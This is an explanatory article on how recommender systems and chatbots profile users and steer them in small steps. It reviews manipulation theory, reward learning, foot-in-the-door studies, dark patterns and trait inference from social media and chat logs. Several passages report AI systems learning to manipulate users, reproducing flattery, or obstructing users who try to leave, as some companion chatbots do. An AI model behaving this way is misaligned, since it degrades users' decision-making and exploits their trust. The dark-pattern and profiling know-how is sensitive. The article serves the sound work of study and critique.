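# Automated manipulation: how AI systems profile users and steer them step by step

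## What is manipulation, and how can it be automated in steps?

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. Salespeople, politicians and relatives have long done it without software. In automated manipulation, software records what a person responds to and uses that record to select the next message, offer or prompt. Social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots have the technical means to do this for millions of people at once. That capability alone doesn't establish that they steer anyone, or that any steering is manipulation, since a good teacher also adapts each lesson to the pupil's last answer.

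An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A woman installs a video app and, over a few evenings, watches home repair clips to the end while skipping almost everything else. The app shows her a one-tap poll about paint colours. When she answers, it thanks her and shows how other users voted. The next evening it invites her to comment on a similar clip, and her comment gets a dozen likes. A week later it suggests that she post her own clip, and then that she join a thirty-day challenge with a badge for each day. She would probably have ignored the challenge on the first evening, but each request was only a little larger than the one she had just accepted.

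The app runs the same loop throughout. It observes what she watches, skips and taps. From this it builds a profile, a stored or inferred picture of her interests, habits and likely responses. It uses the profile to choose the next item or request, records what she does, and updates the profile before choosing again. This is stepwise engagement, a sequence in which each step depends on the last response and makes a further step more likely. Engagement alone means measured use of a service, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

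Simpler versions exist in paid work. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe how Uber reminded drivers of their progress towards an earnings goal when they tried to leave its app, while Lyft set drivers game-like challenges with badges. They add that many drivers probably understand what is going on, so these practices need not be manipulative. The loop is not manipulative in itself either. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn. Such software has to change what students believe to be useful.

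### The technical parts

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Platforms keep the details secret, but Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, pieces together the general method from leaked documents, public statements and employees' accounts. Facebook's system has taken in clicks, likes, shares, comments, cursor movements, reading time and physical location, as well as data from partner websites. Engineers train models on such data to raise figures that track profit, such as time on the platform or the share of displayed advertisements that users click. If a user stays longer or clicks more, the model receives a positive signal. Otherwise it receives a negative one, and its internal settings change. Staff probably also set some parameters by hand, and separate models tend to handle posts, searches and advertisements.

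Graff's invented example, a platform called Sharely, shows what such training can produce. Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. The model had learned that people with profiles like hers tend to click on concert advertisements after seeing party photographs, especially in the evening, and no employee needs to have thought of that combination.

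Chatbots run on language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large body of human writing. Developers usually train these models further on people's ratings of their answers. Conversation suits gradual influence better than a feed does, according to El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long exchange it can move a user in steps too small to notice. Human reviewers see few of these exchanges.

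Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total training reward over time. Engineers define this reward as a score, based for instance on clicks or positive ratings. Suppose that at step *t* the user is in state *s<sub>t</sub>* (her mood, interests and habits), the system shows item *a<sub>t</sub>*, and it receives reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. A system that maximises only *r<sub>t</sub>* gains nothing from changing her, but one that maximises the sum *r<sub>t</sub>* + *r<sub>t+1</sub>* + *r<sub>t+2</sub>* + … can gain by choosing an item that brings little reward now and moves her into a state where later rewards come more easily. As Carroll and colleagues note, no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable enough system that optimises over many steps could shift a user gradually.

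The person in the loop may learn through operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent. For example, the likes on the woman's first comment may lead her to comment again. Shaping means rewarding closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour until the person performs it, as when the app moved her from a tap to a daily challenge. The likes and badges she receives are learner rewards. The extra minutes she spends in the app count towards the training reward, which the software is trained to maximise. These rewards can diverge, because a person may spend more and more time in an app while enjoying it less and less.

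### Manipulation and its neighbours

Susser and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues draw the lines between related forms of influence roughly as follows.

| Form of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject | An assistant gives a user with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break |
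| Manipulation | Exploits weaknesses in how the person decides | A psychiatrist's advertisement reaches people with suspected depression only at the hours when they feel worst |
| Deception | Plants a false belief; a special case of manipulation | Someone gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother |
| Coercion | Removes every acceptable option but one | A threat of violence |
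| Nudging | Changes how options appear without removing any | A cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level |

Nudging overlaps with the other categories. Susser and colleagues consider nutrition labels harmless because they help people reflect. They find the arrangement of food on a cafeteria shelf plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, but they leave open the possibility that the benefit justifies it.

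El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as a form of persuasion. They define a manipulative output as one likely to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that manipulation is hard to separate from other forms of persuasion in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session, and a chatbot can mix methods in the same way.

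### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover all the cases.

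Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is hidden influence, the view that has most influenced debates about technology. People can take an attempt to sway them into account when deciding only if they know about it. This explains why people feel played when they discover they have been manipulated, and it separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

Critics reply that much manipulation is visible. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows two cases from other philosophers. In the first, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels out of guilt. In the second, a worker competing for a promotion openly tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at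 concealment. That may be true of some guilt trips within families, but it does not explain the second case, because the worker never tried to conceal anything.

Klenk acknowledges that if manipulation can be open, something else must distinguish it from coercion. Carroll and colleagues think concealment is probably necessary, because a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Yet the daughter in Klenk's example could still have gone to New York, so coercion seems the wrong word for what her father did. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows the target any real reason to act.

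For software, the answer depends on what has to be hidden. Users may not know how a system makes its decisions, how engineers trained it, or even that it is running, and Carroll and colleagues find no general rule for which kind of ignorance counts. The woman with the video app can see her badges, but not that the app used a record of her earlier responses to choose the size of each request. On the hidden-influence view, if a notice made her understand this, the case could no longer count as manipulation, even if she went on behaving exactly as before.

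Accounts based on bypassing reason avoid that result but have trouble defining "bypassing." If it means that deliberation plays no part, then guilt trips and flattery do not count as manipulation, because their targets still deliberate. But if it covers every influence other than rational argument, then graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for a job interview do count. Some recent accounts therefore focus on damage to reasoning. Massimo Renzo, whose view Noggle discusses, argues that a manipulator turns the target's reasoning against itself. This fits Alice's case rather well, because she deliberates about the concert in a state of mind that the feed has helped to produce.

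### Influence without an intention

Susser and colleagues also require, with good reason, that manipulation be intentional. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon had happened to message her about the concert while she was feeling left out. Her decision might have been just as poor, but we wouldn't say Brandon manipulated her, because he didn't know how she felt.

The requirement of intention is hard to apply when a trained model selects the message. Graff considers whether the intention could belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions of their own, and a company's carefully controlled public statements are weak evidence of them. Each employee may truthfully deny having foreseen the result. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is more controversial still. Lawyers have more options. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes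 that they could infer an AI system's intention from that of its designers, its users or the product, or rely instead on the effects that someone should have foreseen.

A looser standard for the human parties would help. According to Noggle, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. A company that tells software to raise engagement by whatever works could meet that description even if nobody there planned a particular trick.

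Carroll and colleagues define intent by what a system does, without claiming that it has a mind. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts to keep or increase its influence. This approach is difficult because researchers disagree about what counts as planning, and many definitions require knowledge of a model's internal workings that nobody can yet obtain reliably.

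Manipulation can also be defined without reference to intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) counts a behaviour as manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning helps to explain why it occurs. The essay imagines an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that interest users. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda and gun advertisements, which the engineer never intended, because both fascinated and horrified viewers keep watching. The essay contrasts this with Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling his former partner and suddenly has an overwhelming desire to drink. Both influences bypass reasoning, but the algorithm behaves as it does partly because of its effect on people, while the stranger would look the same whatever Daniel felt.

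This seems the most promising answer for systems trained on human responses, since training keeps whatever raises the score. Graff broadly agrees but objects that nobody can usually explain why a large neural network produced a particular output. He prefers to ask whether a company predictably put its users' autonomy at risk when it could have refrained. On this view, the wrong is a form of negligence, whether or not one calls it manipulation.

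### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to the way a person decides, from outcome harm, which follows from the decision. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat better and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder. Conversely, a manipulator who tricks someone into exercising may leave them healthier, but Susser and colleagues still count this as a harm because the person no longer understands why they act as they do.

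*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes that last step. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to test for it. The objection does not apply to outcome harm, but it means that finding a manipulative tactic in a transcript is not enough to show how the tactic affected the reader.

Outcomes are also hard to judge, because the same advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Measuring harm requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, since people's tastes and opinions change without any software. Carroll and colleagues point out that even this comparison is debatable, because "no recommender" could mean a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

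*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses propensity, the frequency of manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, the change in people's beliefs or actions, as a proxy for outcome harm. In the experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. A model can therefore use manipulative tactics often with little effect, and a test that counts only successes would miss this.

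### Directed, learned and incidental manipulation

Software can come to influence people in this way by three routes, and each calls for different evidence.

In the directed case, a person uses the system to manipulate others, for example by having a chatbot pursue a concealed goal or by ordering advertisements that play on known fears. Because the intention is human, the hard questions are the practical ones of what the person asked for and whether it worked. Instructions, contracts and internal documents can settle the first question.

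An AI system can learn to manipulate users without anyone asking it to, if its training reward favours manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that draws users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. Chatbots have a similar problem if the people who rate their answers give high marks to a confident tone even when the content is wrong. An incentive alone doesn't show that a system has learned to manipulate, because the system may have had too little data or training to find the rewarded tactic, or may have settled on another strategy. Researchers need evidence that the system reliably manipulates users and that this behaviour depends on the reward.

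Manipulation is incidental when neither a person nor the reward selected for it. A model that tries actions at random during training may hit on a manipulative one and never repeat it. Language models may also manipulate by imitation, because they learn from novels and internet posts full of flattery, threats and guilt trips, and may reproduce these tactics when a conversation resembles the source. This is incidental because training did not score the tactics by their effect on the user. If flattery happens to earn better ratings, further training on users' approval can turn the incidental habit into a learned one.

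## Why do small steps change what people do?

Training explains why software keeps a tactic that raises its score, but not why the tactic works on people. Psychologists were studying that question long before social media existed, mostly in two kinds of experiment. In one, an experimenter rewards an action and watches whether the person does it more often. In the other, an experimenter makes a small request and later makes a larger one. The woman with the video app encountered both rewards, in the form of likes, and requests that slowly grew.

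### Rewards and their timing

In the 1930s the psychologist B. F. Skinner studied operant conditioning with a box in which a rat could press a lever for food. The food counts as reinforcement if it makes the rat press more often. A rat that has never seen a lever rarely presses one, so the experimenter has little to reward. Shaping solves this problem by rewarding behaviour that gets progressively closer to a press. At first the experimenter gives food whenever the rat turns towards the lever. Once the rat does that often, it gets food only for approaching the lever, then for touching it, and finally for pressing it. Behaviour always varies a little, so at every stage some of the rat's movements come close enough to the next target to earn food. If the experimenter raises the standard too fast, the rat stops getting food and the behaviour fades.

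The method works on people too. Clinicians have paid smokers for successively lower carbon monoxide readings in their breath, so a heavy smoker can earn money long before quitting.

A reward schedule is the rule for when an action earns a reward. Skinner and his colleague Charles Ferster catalogued many of these schedules in the 1950s, and textbooks still introduce the topic with four of them.

| Schedule | When the reward comes | Everyday example | Typical behaviour |
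|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A free coffee after ten purchases | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of actions | A slot machine | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | For the first action after a set time | A daily log-in bonus | Slow at first, quicker as the time approaches |
| Variable interval | For the first action after an unpredictable time | Checking for messages | Slower but steady |

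Behaviour that has earned unpredictable rewards also lasts longer after the rewards stop, and one reason may be that the change is harder to detect. If every press of the lever has produced food, a single press without food is a clear sign that something has changed. But if each press has had a one in ten chance of producing food, a run of *n* failures has probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> even when nothing has changed. Twenty failures in a row would still happen about 12% of the time, and the probability falls below 5% only at 29 failures. The animal has also found food after long runs of failures, so it has learned to keep pressing.

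Regular patterns attract people, as unpredictability does. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry in a competition to steer people's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people online. Each chose between two options 100 times and earned one cent for every reward they found. Each competing algorithm had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option. The winning entry put rewards on the target option in an easily followed pattern with slowly widening gaps. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The algorithm placed most of the other option's rewards at moments when the participant seemed committed to the target and would miss them.

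Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, although both options held the same number of rewards. Favoring the target cost them money. Those who split their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards, while the rest found fewer than 25. The entry beat the best sequence fixed in advance by somewhere between 2 and 8 percentage points, so reacting to each choice helped, but a good fixed sequence achieved most of the effect. The team wrote the entry's rules by hand, and other researchers have since trained software to find such schedules.

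### Do likes work like food pellets?

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether the principles seen in experiments with rats and one-cent choices also apply to posting on social media. They analysed 1,046,857 posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users. The others belonged to forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where fewer people have a financial reason to post.

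The researchers treated a post as a press of the lever and likes as the food, and they modelled how long a person waits before posting again. In their model the net value of a post is

δ = *R* − *C*/τ − R̄τ

Here *R* is the number of likes, τ is the wait since the previous post, *C* is the person's sensitivity to effort, and R̄ is the person's running estimate of their average net reward. Posting in quick succession raises the effort cost, *C*/τ. Waiting longer raises the other cost, R̄τ, which is the reward missed by staying silent and is larger for someone who usually collects many likes. For a given number of likes, the total cost is lowest when τ = √(*C*/R̄), so a higher average reward means a shorter wait. In the model, people drift towards this wait by trial and error, without having to calculate it. If they waited longer than last time and the result was disappointing, they tend to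 wait less before the next post.

This model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a rival model in which each person posts at a steady average pace whatever the response. When their estimated reward rate was high rather than low, Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less. On the three forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%. People's responses to likes varied a good deal, and one of the four groups the researchers identified hardly responded at all.

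Records like these can't establish cause and effect, because a burst of enthusiasm might produce both better posts and more frequent ones. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. Participants believed the likes came from other users, but the researchers drew the number at random, from 0 to 9 per post for half the session and from 10 to 19 for the other half. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce (*p* = 0.013).

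This is decent evidence that likes speed up posting, at least over a short session. It isn't evidence of shaping, because the study measured when people posted, not what they posted, and no system gave out likes to move anyone towards a new behaviour.

Rewards also only partly explain how people post. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on posts by 2,696 Twitter users who had filled in questionnaires on a website about happiness. The best models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep to one's recent pace regardless of likes, and fitted the data better than Lindström's model. More frequent posters relied more on habit, but posting frequency accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that reliance. There was also some sign that frequent posters adjusted less when a post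 did worse than they expected.

Likes may help establish a routine that then continues without them. The study can't confirm this, because it compared different people and didn't follow anyone from their first post to a settled habit. It also found no relationship between these patterns and wellbeing, so a strong response to likes is not in itself a sign of harm.

### A foot in the door

People who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one, even without a reward. Freedman and Fraser named this the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In their first experiment, a man telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a consumer group and asked a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and go through the cupboards, listing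 every household product.

Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed to the visit, compared with 22.2% of those who had received no earlier call. When the caller had asked women whether they would answer his questions but never put the questions to them, 33.3% later agreed. When he had only introduced himself and described his organisation, 27.8% did. Familiarity with the caller therefore explains little of the difference, and answering the questions seems to have mattered more than agreeing to answer them. The figures are rough, since each group contained only 36 women. They also measure only what the women said on the telephone, because the visits never took place.

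In the second experiment, residents first agreed to display a tiny sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had first been asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. About 48% agreed when the first request had involved a different cause, a different task or both, compared with about 17% of people who had received no earlier request.

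Later research has found a much weaker effect. Beaman, Cole and colleagues pooled the early experiments in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small average effect, with nearly half the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, no later study has matched the size of the original effect. The paper also reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. People may have grown warier of requests from strangers, or the original effect may have been unusually large by chance.

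The timing and source of the second request also matter. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether it came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. An earlier small favour raised agreement in three of the four combinations, but the technique backfired when the same person asked again immediately. An app that follows one tap with a bigger request a second later may meet the same resistance, since the user sees both requests as coming from the same source.

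Even the direction of the steps may matter less than it seems. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes an excessive request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) found that using the technique had a correlation of .14 with people agreeing to the request and .08 with them acting on it. If about half of all people comply, a correlation of .08 means a gap of about 8 percentage points between people who first hear the excessive request and people who don't. On the same scale, Freedman and Fraser's first experiment gives a correlation of about .32. The drop from .14 to .08 is a reason for caution about any study that counts only promises.

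### Why would one favour lead to another?

Freedman and Fraser suspected that the small favour changes how people see themselves. Around the same time, the psychologist Daryl Bem developed self-perception theory, the idea that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do. A woman who answers a stranger's questions may conclude that she is a helpful person and act like one when the stranger rings again.

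Other psychologists put more weight on consistency. Refusing now would clash with having agreed before, and people find such clashes uncomfortable. This explanation doesn't require her to learn anything about herself. An explanation based on commitment is more specific. By agreeing, she has taken on an obligation to a particular person or cause, and backing out has a downside, especially if others know she agreed.

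The lawn sign experiment helps to distinguish these explanations. Nearly half of the people who had made a commitment to keeping California beautiful later agreed to the ugly sign, even though that commitment gave them no reason to support a stranger's campaign for safe driving. A new view of themselves could have carried over from one cause to the other. But the rate was far higher when the cause and task matched, so commitment to the cause may well have contributed too.

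In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter in favour of aid for the homeless, then telephoned them a few days later about a food drive. Signing made students more likely to help if they had a clear and stable picture of themselves, but not if their picture was less settled. A simple version of self-perception theory would predict the opposite, because people who are unsure who they are should have the most to learn from their own behaviour. The result fits better with the idea that people want to act in line with the self-image they already have.

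None of the three accounts predicts the backfire when the same person asks twice in a row. People may feel that they have done their share, or they may notice the pressure and resist it. In a 1999 review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger concluded that several processes operate at once and that some work against agreement. This probably best explains why the results vary so much, and it means a designer can't count on a small first step to produce a large second one.

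### Dark patterns: a sequence with no learning

A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make. It can work in steps without profiling users or learning from them, because a designer writes the sequence once and every user sees the same screens.

A hypothetical meditation app offers a free week through a large button. The next screen asks for a card number, "so that your sessions aren't interrupted", with the annual plan already selected and the renewal price in small grey type. Joining takes less than a minute. When a user wants to leave a month later, the option to cancel is three menus deep, under "Membership preferences". The first screen lists the benefits she will lose. The second offers her two months at half price, with a bright button to accept and a pale link to continue cancelling. After a compulsory survey, she has to confirm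 that she wants to cancel by choosing "Cancel" or "Continue", and it isn't obvious which one ends the subscription.

Steps that draw users in each ask for a little more than the last, while steps that delay their leaving each add a little effort and another chance to give up. No single step has to be very effective. If a cancellation process has five screens and each stops a tenth of the people who reach it, about 41% of those who set out to cancel will still be subscribers. Some companion chatbots put similar obstacles into conversation when a user tries to say goodbye.

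Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such designs in two large randomised experiments, published in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). During an online survey, they offered American adults an identity-theft protection plan of doubtful value, free at first and then with a monthly fee. The participants believed the offer was real.

In the control group, people could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The interface recommended and preselected acceptance, and offered "Other options" instead of a plain refusal. Anyone who still tried to decline had to state that they did not want to protect their data and then choose a reason from a list. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group faced the same obstacles plus several screens about identity theft, each with a countdown that delayed the next click, and a confusingly worded final question. In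 that group, 41.9% accepted.

The aggressive version also angered many people, while the mild one did not. This arguably makes the mild version more attractive to a company, which can double its sign-ups without annoying its customers. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Once dark patterns were in place, raising the price of the plan made no detectable difference to how many people accepted it, which suggests that many of those who accepted were not considering the price.

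The second experiment compared individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims about other customers' choices had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act at once had none. The most effective techniques kept people from understanding the choice or made refusal tiring, so they fit the definition of manipulation better than a persuasive slogan would. However, these were one-off decisions within a survey and nobody went on to pay, so the experiments don't show how many people would have cancelled when the first bill arrived.

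### How strong is this kind of influence?

Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day in an app, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. A design change with *d* = 0.5 would add 15 minutes. A change with *d* = 0.04 would add just over a minute, and if we picked one person at random from each group, the person with the new design would spend more time in the app only about 51% of the time.

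The lower figure comes from research on nudges. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and found a respectable average effect of *d* = 0.43. This average is too high because journals prefer positive results. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and small studies usually reach statistical significance only if their measured effect happens to be large. In the same year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data with statistical models that estimate how much is missing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the average effect after this correction was *d* = 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

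Other research on compliance has had similar trouble. One well-known technique is to add "but you are free to refuse" to a request. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) found only seven studies with a low risk of bias. Their combined effect was 0.11 on a scale almost identical to *d*, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40, so the technique might have no effect.

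By a common conversion, Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild dark patterns had an effect of about *d* = 0.55, and their aggressive ones about 0.96. The algorithm that exploited people's liking for patterns reached 1.16, but that figure is not quite comparable because each person's score summed 100 choices. Summing evens out chance variation and makes *d* larger than it would be for a single decision. Even so, these effects are many times the corrected average for nudges.

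The results are compatible. If nine nudges out of ten do nothing and the tenth has an effect of 0.4, the average is 0.04. The average can also be near zero if a message persuades some people and puts off others. Maier and colleagues found real variation in almost every category of nudge they examined, so some nudges may work well even though the typical one does not. The techniques also differ in kind. People can easily ignore a reminder or a healthier item at eye level, whereas a trick question or a five-screen cancellation process makes refusal harder.

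A company can also try twenty versions of a screen on its own customers and keep the one that sells most, so it has no reason to use the average nudge. Some of that version's success will be luck, and it will probably do less well afterwards than it did in the test. But the company is searching for the unusually effective nudges that an average hides, and it can do this without anyone knowing why the winning version works.

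## What can a system learn about a user?

A company that tests twenty versions of a screen learns which one works best on average. If it also keeps a profile of each user, it can look for the version that works best on that user. How much it gains depends on what goes into the profile and how often the profile is right.

### Where a profile comes from

Users provide some facts themselves. When the woman with the video app signed up, she probably gave her age and an email address. Advertisers can also upload customer lists containing facts she gave to someone else, which the platform matches with its own accounts.

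She leaves behavioural traces without any effort. The app records which clips she finishes, how long she pauses before scrolling on, what she taps and when she comes back. Each trace is ambiguous. A forty-second pause on a clip about damp may mean that she has a damp wall or that the doorbell rang. Over hundreds of clips, the effects of interruptions tend to cancel out, while a real interest keeps showing up.

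When a user is new, the system relies on data about people who resemble her. One common method gives each user a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the lists during training until people who behave alike have similar ones. If people with lists like hers usually move on from tiling to plumbing, the app will show her plumbing clips before she has shown any interest in plumbing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the same approach for chatbots, which can learn from how a user edits an answer or continues a conversation.

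A language model can build a profile of a user from what they say in conversation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for a model to list every lasting attribute it can infer from the user's messages, with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each. A fact that the user states outright gets at least 0.9, and a weak hint gets between 0.3 and 0.59. The scores are the model's own estimates, so someone would have to check whether guesses scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

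### From traces to a probability

Suppose the app wants to estimate whether the woman will accept its invitation to the thirty-day challenge. In this invented case, 5% of the users it invited in the past accepted, which gives odds of 1 to 19. A simple statistical model called logistic regression learns from those records how much each trace raises or lowers the odds. Finishing most home repair clips multiplies them by 3, a comment in the past week by 2, and returning at the same time every evening by 1.5. For a user with all three traces,

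odds = 1/19 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9/19

probability = odds / (1 + odds) = 9/28 ≈ 32%

If she ignores the invitation, and past records show that this halves the odds of accepting the next one, her probability of accepting it falls to about 19%. Larger models use thousands of traces and account for interactions between them, but they also produce a probability.

The app still predicts that she will refuse. But if it sends 1,000 invitations to people like her, about 320 will accept, compared with 50 if it picks people at random. Such a profile is useful to the company even though most of the people selected with it refuse.

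### What Facebook likes revealed

The best-known early study of this kind is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel. It used the Facebook likes, personal details and psychological test results of more than 58,000 American volunteers. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers started with a grid showing which of about 55,000 items each volunteer had liked. They compressed it into 100 components, each a pattern of likes that tend to occur together, and used the components to predict other characteristics.

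Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. It could do the same for a gay man and a straight man 88% of the time, and for a Black and a white American 95% of the time. This measure is called the area under the curve (AUC), and random guessing would score 50%.

A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 people have some trait, and a model with an AUC of 88% flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. It flags 40 people who have the trait and 190 who don't, so only about 17% of the flagged people have it. An advertiser may not mind these errors, but they could be disastrous for someone wrongly labeled as gay in a country that punishes homosexuality.

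For traits that vary by degree, researchers usually report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they match the scores perfectly. If predictions and scores both follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly placing someone above or below average is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. At a correlation of 0.40, the placement is correct about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

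Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared software with people in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Predictions from Facebook likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with participants' own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. By the formula above, the software would place people on the correct side of the average about 69% of the time and the friends about 66%, so the gap is smaller than the title suggests. The comparison also favours the software, which had learned the typical pattern of scores from thousands of other people's questionnaires.

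Other studies have mostly found weaker predictions. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, in which the correlations between social media traces and the five main personality traits ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Income is about as predictable. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) reached a correlation of 0.43 from likes and status updates in a sample of 2,623 Americans, and 0.49 after adding facts such as age and education.

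### What language models infer from chats

The Facebook researchers needed thousands of people with known traits before they could predict anyone else's. A language model can guess a user's traits immediately because its training text already links topics and phrasing to kinds of people.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They first removed messages in which users openly described themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. Then they asked Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

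The model's guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, out of 1. F1 combines how often a guess is right with how many members of each group the model finds. Always answering "India" would have been right for 43% of these users but would have scored only about 0.26, because it misses everyone from the other three countries. The first 5% of a person's history already contained most of the information about country and gender.

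The errors were systematic. The model identified half of the women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Its explanations showed that it associated technical questions with men, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with the young. A system that used these guesses would often address a Pakistani woman who writes software as an American man.

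Chats about mental health can expose more personal facts. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a user and another played the chatbot. Each of the 240 simulated users had a profile of 21 attributes from a real American health survey, and instructions to keep personal information private by default. Another model then read the conversation and recovered between 33% and 41% of the profile. When it made a guess, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 94.3% of the time, though three guesses is a lenient standard for attributes with only a few possible values. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and short conversations were not clearly safer than long ones. Real people may reveal more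 or less than the simulated users did.

The evidence on whether language models can infer personality is mixed. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz, who found that language models could predict personality from social media posts about as well as specialised software. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality from natural speech, and urged caution. Part of the error may come from the questionnaire used to measure personality, which had only ten items.

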